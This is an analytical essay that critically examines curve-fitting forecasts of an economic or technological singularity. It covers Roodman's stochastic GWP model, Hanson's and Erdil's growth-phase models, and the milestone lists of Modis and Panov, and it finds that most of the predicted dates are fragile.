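Even if we accept the waves, the date is less certain than ± 10 years suggests. The population data had a second solution with waves, which gave 2079. For the Dow Jones, Johansen and Sornette needed a still more complicated formula, and they rejected most of the fits because the parameters looked implausible compared with those from earlier stock-market crashes. The five remaining fits gave 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The errors of the first two differ by less than 0.01%, and the third is only about 0.3% worse than the best. Johansen and Sornette emphasised that 2053 was close to the 2056 they got from population, but the data hardly favour 2053 over 2046 or 2067.

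The ± 10 itself comes from refitting the population curve to eight overlapping versions of the same series, with a few points removed from one end or the other, or one point added. Seven of the dates lie between 2043 and 2062. They left out the eighth, 2034, as a significant discrepancy. Removing ancient figures made little difference, but the fits that start at year 0 and stop at different recent dates show a pattern:

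| Last population figure | Fitted blow-up date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Adding the single figure for October 1999 moved the date by six years. The later series include more of the slowdown in population growth after 1970, which Johansen and Sornette regard as a rounding-off near the singularity. Slower growth tends to make the fitted date later. Between the first row and the last, the number of years still to go fell by two. It would have fallen by about 30 if the fits had been converging on a fixed date.

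## Adding randomness to get a range of dates

If a plague kills a third of the population, the smaller population will have fewer ideas for generations, which should delay everything later on the curve. A smooth curve fitted to the data leaves out this delay, because it assumes that any gap between the curve and the data is either an error in the data or a disturbance that doesn't shift the rest of the curve. The resulting error range can be far too narrow.

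In 1993, Kremer predicted growth over each interval from the population at its start, so an early plague would affect his later predictions. But he added the same kind of random error to every interval, whatever its length. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent, because a shock in one five-year period changes growth in the next. Applying a five-year rule twice therefore gives a different spread of outcomes from applying the same rule once to ten years. This matters a lot for GWP, because the first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart.

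### A growth law with shocks in it

Roodman's solution was to let shocks arrive continuously. If Y is GWP, then over a very short time dt,

growth in Y = (s·Y^B + δ)·dt + σ·Y^(B/2)·dW

The term s·Y^B is the growth law from before. The constant δ is normally negative and represents decay, such as people forgetting skills. The last term is new and adds random shocks, where dW is a shock that is zero on average and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, and Y determines later growth, so a lucky or unlucky century has lasting effects.

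The model is easier to picture by plotting Y^(−B) over time. If B = 1, this is 1/Y, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. Shocks make the line fluctuate as it falls, and the blow-up date is when it first reaches zero.

Roodman chose the shock term largely for convenience. It turns the model into one that mathematicians had already solved and that financial economists use, so there is a formula for the probability of any future GWP. But B now controls both how growth accelerates and how the shocks increase with the size of the economy, and he warns that the model may therefore misjudge how random history has been.

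### Fitting the model and rerunning history

The preferred fit uses GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. A computer searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make each figure as probable as possible, given the one before. Because the oldest figures are so uncertain, Roodman gives them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The estimated decay rate is about 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. To test the method, he generated artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a method like Kremer's. He acknowledges that this test favoured his method because his own model had generated the histories.

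Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate history, starting from a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty simulations he plots, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. Across 10,000 simulations, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The fit is good, but less impressive than it sounds because he chose the model's parameters to fit the same data.

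### What the range covers

When the model starts from actual GWP in 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, a blow-up by 2046 is therefore slightly less likely than not.

The ±16 years is the uncertainty about the median blow-up date, which is uncertain because nobody knows the parameters exactly. It doesn't include the spread that chance adds. With the best-fit values, Roodman's formula puts 95% of simulated blow-ups between about 2038 and 2062 (this range is calculated from his formula, not a figure he gives). A range for the blow-up date in a single future has to include both kinds of uncertainty, so it must be wider than either one alone.

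The spread of simulated takeoff dates is roughly proportional to the median wait, with most simulated histories taking between 0.7 and 1.5 times that long. The dates span thousands of years when the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE, but only a couple of decades when it starts in 2019, because the median wait is then just 28 years. The narrow range is therefore wrong if the model is wrong about the takeoff being close.

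The model also gives a chance of less than 1 in 10^69 that the economy never blows up. The chance is so small because the economy in the model can avoid a blow-up only if bad luck and decay shrink it below about $70 million, roughly a millionth of its size in 2019. The fitted model leaves out falling birth rates and limits on natural resources, which Roodman adds only in a separate simulation, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the real chance.

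Roodman says in a footnote that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's correct structure. His other fits give some idea of how much even modest modeling choices affect the results.

| GWP series, from 10,000 BCE | B | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| To 2019, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| To 2019, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
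| De Long's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Using yearly data after 1950 moves the median to 2073, which is outside the 2047 ± 16 range. There is a reasonable argument for using ten-yearly data instead. Booms and recessions tend to reverse within a few years, and in yearly data these reversals could make the model underestimate the long-run tendency to accelerate. The yearly fits also do worse on Roodman's statistical checks. Still, the range alone doesn't show how much the date depends on this choice.

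The third row is more worrying for the forecast. With data up to 2000, the blow-up was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 28 years away. Nineteen years had passed and the date had come only three years closer. (The date from De Long's series is already four years in the past.)

### Predicting each figure from the earlier ones

Roodman also tested the model against data it hadn't been fitted to. He fitted it only to data up to 1700, then simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. He repeated this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data.

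If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile. Under the model, the chance of this at any three given dates is 1 in 1,000. The four results from 1990 onwards are all low (the technical paper dates the low run from 1960). Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

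The early failure supports the view that the industrial revolution was a jump. The recent one directly affects the forecast date, because the timing of the blow-up depends on how fast the economy is growing now. The table below compares the growth rate that Roodman's fitted values imply for an economy of each size with the growth that followed in his data. The implied rates come from the smooth part of the model, without shocks.

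| Year | Growth implied by the economy's size | Actual average growth to the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 2019 | 7.1% | |

Implied growth more than quadruples, while actual growth falls and then levels off. This mismatch doesn't count heavily against the model because the model allows for enormous shocks. For an economy the size of 2019's, the fitted values imply that growth typically varies by about 10 percentage points from year to year. In Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has only ranged from −0.7% to 7.3%. With so much randomness, a slow decade looks like mild bad luck. This seems to be the kind of misjudgment he warned about when he tied the size of the shocks to B.

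### The growth that a 2047 blow-up needs

With B = 0.55, the smooth curve discussed earlier requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019 to blow up in 2047, and about 9% today to blow up in twenty years. The 6.5% is a little below the 7.1% in the table because shocks slow compound growth (a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves you 1% worse off), so a path with shocks needs a slightly higher underlying rate to reach the same date.

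The two requirements are the same, since 2047 is now about twenty years away. A curve that was growing at 6.5% in 2019 and heading for 2047 would have reached about 9% by now.

World output grew by 2.9% in 2019 in Roodman's series, and growth in the mid-2020s has stayed around 3%. So growth was less than half of what the curve required in 2019 and is about a third of what it requires now. Even a blow-up in 2063, the late end of the 95% range, would require growth of about 5% today.

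A blow-up in the 2040s is still possible, since growth could jump back up to the curve. But the forecast would then depend on a sudden jump within a few years, which there is no sign of in the recent data, rather than on the steady acceleration that made the curve attractive.

### Whether B has to equal 1

Roodman objected to Garfinkel's use of B = 1 as the test. Garfinkel's draft stated the hypothesis as growth "roughly proportional to the level of economic output", which is close to what Kremer and von Foerster had found for population. Roodman thought the draft therefore mostly tested whether Kremer was right, even though any B above 0 would point towards a singularity.

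Roodman's results firmly reject B = 1, as his estimate is about nine standard errors below 1 and about eleven above 0. If the choice were only between these values, he would agree with Garfinkel that growth hasn't been proportional to size, but he would still get a blow-up in 2047.

Roodman seems right about the logic, but that doesn't settle the dispute. The eleven standard errors come from fitting one value of B to the whole record, including the industrial revolution. His formal comparison rejects a single exponential growth rate for all 12,000 years, which hardly anyone believes in, but doesn't test his curve against two or three separate jumps. In Garfinkel's regression on the data before 1700, the range for B included 0, so even a single exponential rate remains possible for that period.

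### Davidson's reasons for limited trust

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, analysed this model in much of his early research on growth forecasts. He ended up giving it little weight in predicting when AI will transform the economy.

One reason is that, by his reckoning, the model's median prediction for 2020 was 7% growth, when the richest economies were growing at about 2%. This matters because in an accelerating model the early doublings of the growth rate take longest. Going from 2% to 24% takes about three and a half doublings, and a model that starts at 7% skips the slower half of them.

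Davidson tried forcing the model to start from lower growth. In the original model, the median date for growth reaching 30% a year is 2043. The median moves to about 2075 if growth starts at 3.5%, the recent world average, and to 2110 or later if it starts at 2%. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, and he notes that they would overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. But he would put more weight on them than on the original.

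Davidson's other main reason is that the theory behind the model relies on the idea feedback loop, but extra output stopped leading to extra people in about 1880, with the demographic transition. Growth can still accelerate in this theory with a fixed population, but only under more extreme assumptions, which fit badly with the steady growth of the last century.

Roodman makes a serious counterargument. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology, grows steadily. Roodman shows that if every input responds to output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to explode or to decay. On this view, the last century's steady growth is what needs explaining, and it may turn out to be a pause.

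Davidson used to find this persuasive but changed his mind. In semi-endogenous growth models, each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers. The number of researchers did grow at a roughly steady rate, so these models explain steady growth without assuming it. They can also explain the earlier acceleration, when extra output still led to population growth. Davidson's explanation seems stronger for forecasting from today, because it fits both periods, while Roodman's model fits the recent one poorly.

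Advanced AI could restore the old feedback if more output paid for more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas. Davidson thinks Roodman's model may then become a better guide. But he notes that the details would differ, because people can copy AI systems and might be reluctant to hand tasks over to them. The model can't predict when the feedback will return, because it assumes the feedback never went away. Someone who argues that growth will explode in the 2040s, and that only AI could cause it, is therefore relying on a date calculated as if something like advanced AI were already at work.

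## Fitting history as a sequence of growth phases

Steady growth since the 1950s fits a growth phase better than an accelerating curve. But a forecaster who assumes phases has to predict the next jump from only two or three earlier ones.

### Hanson's two versions

Hanson knew of nobody who had formally fitted such a model to long-run output before his 2000 paper. He took De Long's estimates of world output, replaced those for the earliest periods with newer estimates going back to two million BCE, and measured output by how many people it could support at subsistence. He first fitted a plain sum of exponential terms to the resulting 54 data points.

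Three terms fitted visibly badly. With four, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the fourth term, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, was hard to interpret. Hanson thought it only slowed the model's transition from farming to industry. In a plain sum, a term that doubles every 15 years goes from 10% to 90% of output in about a century, but the real acceleration took longer.

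His second version therefore let phases overlap. It combines an old phase x and a new phase y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. The growth rate of C is an average of the two phases' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. At a = 1 this is the plain sum. When a is large, the economy switches to the faster phase almost at once, and when a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time.

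| Version | Phase | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 so far |
| Overlapping | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Overlapping | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
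| Overlapping | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 so far |

Both versions have eight adjustable numbers. The overlapping one fits slightly better, and Hanson prefers it. In that version, a is 2.4 for the shift to farming and 0.094 for the shift to industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

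With a = 0.094, the industrial revolution is extremely slow. The weight on industry rises from 10% around 1800 to 90% around 2230, and only reached the halfway point in 2020. This implies that growth was about 5.7% in 2020 and is still rising towards nearly 12% a year, but actual growth has been around 3%. Hanson's preferred version therefore overpredicts growth in recent decades, as Roodman's rival model does.

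### Working out the next phase

To forecast from the table, Hanson assumed that the next shift would resemble the earlier ones in how much growth sped up and in how many doublings came before it.

In the overlapping version, the doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3, a factor of about 144. Another speed-up of that size would reduce the doubling time to a little over two weeks. Speed-ups the size of the earlier ones would reduce it to 1.3 or 2.1 weeks. The plain sum gives a much wider range, from about three weeks to four years, because its unnamed phase splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones.

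If industry dominates for as many doublings as farming did, the next transition will come after about 7.6 doublings, since farming dominated for 6,875 years, from 4856 BCE to 2020. At 6.3 years each, those doublings take 48 years and end in about 2068 (Hanson's figure is 2067). Hanson also counted by how much each phase had added to output, and used the growth of animal brains as an extra, earlier phase with about 16 doublings.

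| If industry lasts as long as: | Unnamed phase | Farming | Hunting | Brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, by growth added | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Overlapping, by growth added | none | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Overlapping, by doublings while dominant | none | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates have already passed, and only one falls in the next twenty years. That one comes from the version Hanson liked less. The later dates in the bottom row also depend on output doubling every 6.3 years. At the present pace of about 20 years per doubling, 7.6 doublings from 2020 would take until about 2170.

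Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The overlapping version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But the overlapping version got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

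By 1900, though, industrial growth was well under way, so a forecast from 1700 is a harder test. Suppose the forecaster knows the farming growth rate and has seen only one phase end. Hunting lasted 8.7 doublings in the plain sum, and 8.7 farming doublings from 4700 BCE would end in about 2780, more than a thousand years after the next phase took over in 1730. The error is only about 1.2 doublings, which is quite good for a rule based on one example. But at today's pace, 1.2 doublings take about 24 years, which is longer than the twenty-year window.

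Hanson seems to have become less confident as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the century. In the December version he changed this to "could see", and the abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason to expect the timing of growth phases to follow any pattern.

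### Hanson's forecast of 2150

A few months before the first draft of that paper, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, used a completely different model and put the change about a century and a half away, or around 2150. In this model, growth depends on how much people save and on what their investments return. With the preferences Hanson takes as standard, his equations reduce to

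growth in total output = (p − n)·f/(1 − f)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future (3% a year), n is population growth, and f is the savings rate divided by the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. As f approaches 1, growth becomes unlimited.

Hanson estimated that f was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, an average rise of a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 100% in about 2140, or in about 2155 at the slightly slower pace since 1905.

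In this model, the change doesn't have to come from a single invention, and Hanson doubted that it could. To cause it, an invention would have to raise the return on the worst project that people still think worth funding, which means improving almost every kind of investment at once. Even making electricity free to produce would have little effect at first, because most of its price covers delivery.

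Four days after the date on this essay, Hanson sent the mailing-list message that put a faster phase within about 50 years. The two forecasts were a century apart. When Finney (2004) forwarded a later Hanson essay, *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, to another mailing list, he asked how Hanson reconciled the two views.

The forwarded essay contains a partial answer. Human labour receives about 70% of world income, so machines that could do almost everything people do would affect nearly every investment. This would meet the condition in the 1998 essay, but it doesn't show when such machines will arrive. Hanson thought that writing the software might take centuries at the pace so far, and he expected people to scan and simulate human brains first, within half a century or so. He got his growth-phase date, within about seventy years of 2004, by counting doublings.

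He also suggested that during the shift, growth of 6% in 2040 might become 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Anyone waiting for clear evidence in the growth figures would have only a few years to react.

### Erdil's random waiting times

In the Metaculus essay *Phase Transitions and AGI*, Ege Erdil took the lengths of past phases from Hanson but didn't assume that the next one would match them. He treated the number of doublings in a phase as random. In his preferred version, each doubling has the same chance of ending the phase, and the forecaster estimates that chance from the past.

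Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, which makes 16.4, and Erdil counts about 10 so far for industry. That gives 26.4 doublings in total, during which two phases ended. If the forecaster starts with no particular view about the rate (Erdil uses a standard "uninformative" prior), the chance of a shift within the next x doublings is

**1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²**

For two doublings, the formula gives 1 − (26.4/28.4)², or about 14%, which matches the figure Erdil got by simulation. At the present pace, the next twenty years will bring roughly one doubling, for which the formula gives about a 7% chance of a shift. The median wait for a shift under the formula is about 11 more doublings, or more than two centuries at that pace.

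Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer phases. It gives a probability of about 5% for two doublings, and its median is well over a hundred doublings. He trusted it less because that much growth may be physically impossible.

These numbers are the forecaster's starting point before looking at any evidence about AI. A 14% chance means odds of about 6 to 1 against. To bring the odds to even, the evidence would have to be six times as likely if a shift were coming within two doublings as if it weren't. For a shift within one doubling, the factor is about 13. Erdil thought the evidence from AI came nowhere near even the factor of six. His view could change as AI improves, but the required factors come from the growth data.

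He thinks AI has a 65% chance of causing the next shift and is almost certain to be a sign of it. If something else causes the shift, he expects growth to be so fast that artificial general intelligence soon follows. He compares this to atomic bombs, which didn't cause the industrial revolution but clearly belong to the industrial phase. So if advanced AI appeared around the time of a shift, that wouldn't prove AI had caused it.

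### Whether the phases are real

In the comments on Erdil's essay, defenders of smooth acceleration accepted a fairly clear break at the start of farming but doubted the one at the start of industry. The main example was Britain, where output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, then about 2% a year until the early 1900s. Growth of 0.6% doubles output in a little over a century, whereas farming societies had typically taken about a thousand years to double it. One commenter asked whether the shift had already happened by 1476.

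Erdil guessed that it began in the first half of the 17th century and ended around 1815. He had been impressed by a clear break in British output per person in the middle of the 17th century. But the break didn't appear in total output, and he realised the English Civil War might have caused it. He conceded that the British figures favoured a smoother model over phases.

World output also accelerated gradually. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0, using De Long's estimates. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. If growth had jumped straight from a farming rate to an industrial one, few doubling times would fall in between. But the two most recent doublings are listed as 20 years and more than 20, which is easier to explain if growth has settled into a phase.

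Erdil's main argument was that output per person in Britain and the United States had grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. A commenter replied with British figures of £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, which imply growth of about 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. The commenter admitted that a hyperbolic model would have predicted a roughly fourfold increase in the growth rate, and that the slowdown since 1960 was a bigger problem.

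They also disagreed about how much credit a good fit deserves. Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters, which let it fit a wide range of histories, while Roodman's has four. Erdil sketched a growth-phase model with five (the typical length of a phase, the size and spread of the speed-up, the yearly noise, and the smoothness of the transition) but hadn't fitted it. The commenter proposed a useful check, generating ten random histories from Roodman's model and fitting growth phases to them. If these histories looked as much like a series of phases as the real record does, as the commenter expected, Hanson's close fit would be poor evidence that phases exist.

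By the end, Erdil accepted that the hyperbolic model might score better at predicting growth in general. He still wouldn't use it to predict sudden jumps, such as output growing more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took. The commenter answered that this has happened at most once, so it provides little evidence for choosing between the models, but Erdil counted two cases.

Hanson looked for support in archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued against a revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, which would add another break to his sequence of growth phases, and cited evidence that hunters used stone-tipped spears far earlier than archaeologists had thought. However, evidence that apparent revolutions were gradual also fits smooth acceleration. He also dated the speed-up in growth during the shift to farming to between about 100,000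 and 5,000 years ago, whereas in his earlier overlapping fit most of that shift took about 2,400 years.

### How much two shifts can tell us

Even if Erdil's model is right, two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% range for the chance of a shift runs from about 1% to 19% per doubling, and the 7% estimate for the next twenty years is an average over that whole range.

The evidence for the hunting phase is also thin. The count of roughly nine doublings comes from a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago and an estimate of about 4 million at the start of farming. If the phase had started with 100,000 people, it would have lasted only about five doublings. Erdil notes that the phase might have begun 200,000 years ago instead of two million.

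Hanson would say that Erdil's method ignores how similar in length the phases were. If phase lengths were as random as Erdil assumes, two of them would be this similar only about one time in twelve, which is mild evidence for a typical length of around eight doublings. But by Erdil's count the industrial phase has already passed eight doublings, so either a shift is overdue or the phases were less regular than this similarity suggests.

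It also matters which events are counted. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts fit it too. If this is right, productivity doesn't have a constant doubling time within a phase, and recent history contains more breaks than Hanson's table does.

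The same formula can be applied to each of these choices, taking the next twenty years as one doubling.

| Events counted, and the unit of waiting | Chance of a shift in twenty years |
|---|---|
| Ends of hunting and farming, in doublings | 7% |
| The same, plus the end of brain growth after 16 doublings | 7% |
| Ends of hunting and farming, in doublings, Pareto version | 2–3% |
| Ends of hunting and farming, in years | 0.002% |
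| Philippon's productivity breaks, in years | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is for a much smaller event, since none of those breaks multiplied growth a hundredfold. Measuring the wait in years instead of doublings makes the chance of a large shift negligible, because hunting lasted nearly two million years. Doublings seem the better unit if larger economies produce more chances to discover a new way of growing, as Hanson suggests. But that is an assumption about what causes shifts, and two past shifts are too few to test it well.

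One commenter on Erdil's essay objected that the word "phase" makes two possibly unrelated events look like the start of a series. Erdil replied that assuming 3% growth forever is also a model, and a worse one over thousands of years, but this doesn't narrow down the date of the transition.

### Transitions that come sooner each time

Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity*, starts from Valentin Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, in which a new level of control appears above an existing one. Simple reflexes control an animal's reactions to its surroundings, learned associations control reflexes, thought controls associations, and culture controls thought. Potapov claims that capacity grows exponentially at each level and that the wait for the next transition shrinks geometrically.

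Infinitely many of these waits could add up to a finite time, like the shrinking waves that Johansen and Sornette fitted. Hanson's phases would also shrink, from about 50 years for industry to a few months for the next one, but he projects only one more shift or so because he expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades.

Potapov also thinks growth will probably follow an S-shaped curve and eventually slow down, rather than become infinite. He predicts that some transition will happen, probably within a few decades, and that the new system's complexity will double in less than half a year. He thinks genetically enhanced people who improved genetics further could cause the transition instead of AI, but that AI is more likely to come first because software develops faster than children grow up.

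Potapov acknowledges that Turchin's theory has no timeline, so he takes one from other people's lists of key events in evolution and technology. His estimate of a few decades is therefore no more reliable than those lists. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* also bases its forecast on shrinking phases, but it uses selected phase transitions in technology and puts the singularity much later, in the early 22nd century.

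Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* describes a similar division of history, with periods of 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, followed by one that began in 1955 and will last 135 to 160 years. Each period is shorter than the last, but not by a constant factor. The factor is about 3, then 18, then between 3 and 4. A threefold reduction from 525 years would end the current period in about 2130, while an eighteenfold reduction would have ended it in 1984.

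## Dating the transition from lists of historical milestones

Potapov took his timeline from other people's lists of key events. Forecasters using this method list the most important events since the origin of life, measure the gap between each event and the next, and check whether the gaps shrink by a roughly constant factor. If they do, adding up the remaining gaps gives an end date, as with Johansen and Sornette's shrinking waves. The method doesn't require figures for population or output.

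If each gap is α times shorter than the one before, and the last two events happened in years t₁ and t₂, the end date is

**T = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁)/(α − 1)**

### Two lists and one curve

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list in 2002 and reprinted it in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). Its 28 milestones, drawn from 13 sources, run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. Most milestones are averages over a cluster of events. He assumed that all of them were about equally important, so the first orangutans count for about as much as the industrial revolution. He also assumed that the complexity each milestone added was inversely proportional to the wait for the next.

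The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the singularity in 2045. At about the same time Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, made his own list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, so a gap of 100 years is a rate of 0.01 events a year. He then searched for the end date that gave the best hyperbola:

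rate = C/(T − t)

For the Modis–Kurzweil list he got T = 2029 and C = 2.05, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.9989. For Panov's list he got T = 2027 and C = 1.9, with an R² of 0.9991. Since C is about 2, the wait for the next event is always about half the time left until T. In 1829, 200 years before 2029, events were coming about once a century, and in 29 CE about once every thousand years.

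Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, and Korotayev objects that an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite date. They disagree partly about whether the horizontal axis should count milestones or years. If the rate grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, it is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in years.

Korotayev had doubted such lists. He still has many complaints about which events Modis and Panov chose and how they dated them, but the fits were so close that he came to believe the pattern was real. He was also struck that von Foerster's population curve has the same form and ends in 2026, though he attributes the near-identical dates largely to coincidence. He expects a slowdown around the end date, and has told IQ.HSE, a site run by his university, that global acceleration is already over.

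### How well the fit fixes the date

Even an R² of 0.999 doesn't fix the date precisely. The gaps in the Modis–Kurzweil list range from 6 billion years to 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million, so errors in single gaps have little effect on R². A typical gap can miss the curve by about 20% without lowering R² below 0.9989. The end date also makes almost no difference to the older events. Moving it from 2029 to 2050 changes the time left, counted from the year 1, by 1%.

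Fitting Modis's dates with the end fixed at either 2000 or 2100 still gives an R² above 0.998. So the billions of years of data support the general shape, but the date depends on the few most recent events. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's.

The agreement between the two lists is better evidence, because Modis and Panov worked independently and had no source in common. The events they chose differ a lot. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov lists seven, with little overlap. Korotayev takes the agreement despite these differences as a sign that both men were sampling the same underlying process.

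However, any other events at the same dates would give the same curve. The appendix to Modis's 2024 paper dates the start of agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago. The two labels seem to have been swapped, since Korotayev found a similar misprint in a popular version of the list but not in the academic original. Swapping them back would not change the gaps between dates, so the forecast would stay the same. Two lists of quite different events will give similar curves if both authors include more events the closer they get to their own time.

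Other claims of agreement are weaker. Nazaretyan (2017) wrote in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, and the American, Kurzweil, never calculated when a hyperbola would end, and that the Russian, Panov, calculated a date of 2004.

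### Running Panov's rule forward

Panov found that each gap between events in his list was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) applied this factor to the most recent events.

The gap between 1830 and 1950 is 120 years. Dividing repeatedly by 2.67 gives further gaps of about 45, 17, 6 and 2 years, so the next events should come in about 1995, 2012, 2018 and 2020. The remaining gaps add up to 120/1.67, or 72 years, which puts the end of the series in about 2022 (Turchin's rounding gives 2021).

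Turchin noticed that the first two predicted dates fell close to real turning points. The Cold War ended and the internet spread in the early 1990s, and the current boom in neural networks began around 2012. He therefore replaced the predicted dates with 1991 and 2012 and applied the rule again. The gap between them is 21 years, so the next date is 2012 + 21/1.67, or 2024.6.

Both end dates have passed. Under the second version, revolutions should have followed in 2020 and 2023, with infinitely many more by August 2024. When Turchin updated his paper in late 2021, his only candidate for the 2020 revolution was the Covid pandemic, and he saw no other sign that history was speeding up.

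With a factor of 2.67, the rule always places the end after the last event by 60% of the gap between the last two events. The table shows the results for successive pairs of events from Panov's list, and then for Turchin's pair. Where Panov gives a range, the calculation uses the midpoint.

| Last two events | Gap (years) | End date |
|---|---|---|
| First states (3500 BCE), Iron Age empires (650 BCE) | 2,850 | about 1060 |
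| Iron Age empires (650 BCE), start of the Middle Ages (515) | 1,164 | about 1210 |
| Start of the Middle Ages (515), printing and manufacture (1500) | 985 | 2090 |
| Printing and manufacture (1500), steam and electricity (1835) | 335 | 2036 |
| Steam and electricity (1835), information revolution (1950) | 115 | 2019 |
| Information revolution (1950), end of the communist bloc (1991) | 41 | 2016 |
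| Turchin's replacements (1991 and 2012) | 21 | 2025 |

The last three rows agree to within a decade only because their gaps are short. If the last two events are 21 years apart, the predicted end date can be at most 13 years after the second one.

So the forecast depends on which recent events count, and it is hard to tell so soon afterwards which of them belong on a list with the industrial revolution. Suppose the latest event is the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If 2012 also counts, the end comes in 2028. If it doesn't, and the previous event was in 1991, the end comes in 2041. Nearly any other choice of recent events would also put the end within the next twenty years. Even if the latest milestone came this year, the one before it would have to be more than 33 years old to push the end past 2046.

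### Fitting an S-curve to the same events

*The Singularity in Big History* describes readings of the milestones that range from a coming singularity to a bounded S-curve to no pattern at all. Modis prefers the S-curve, in which growth speeds up until the halfway point and then slows. He plots complexity against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date, fits both an S-curve and an exponential, and converts the results back into years.

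| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

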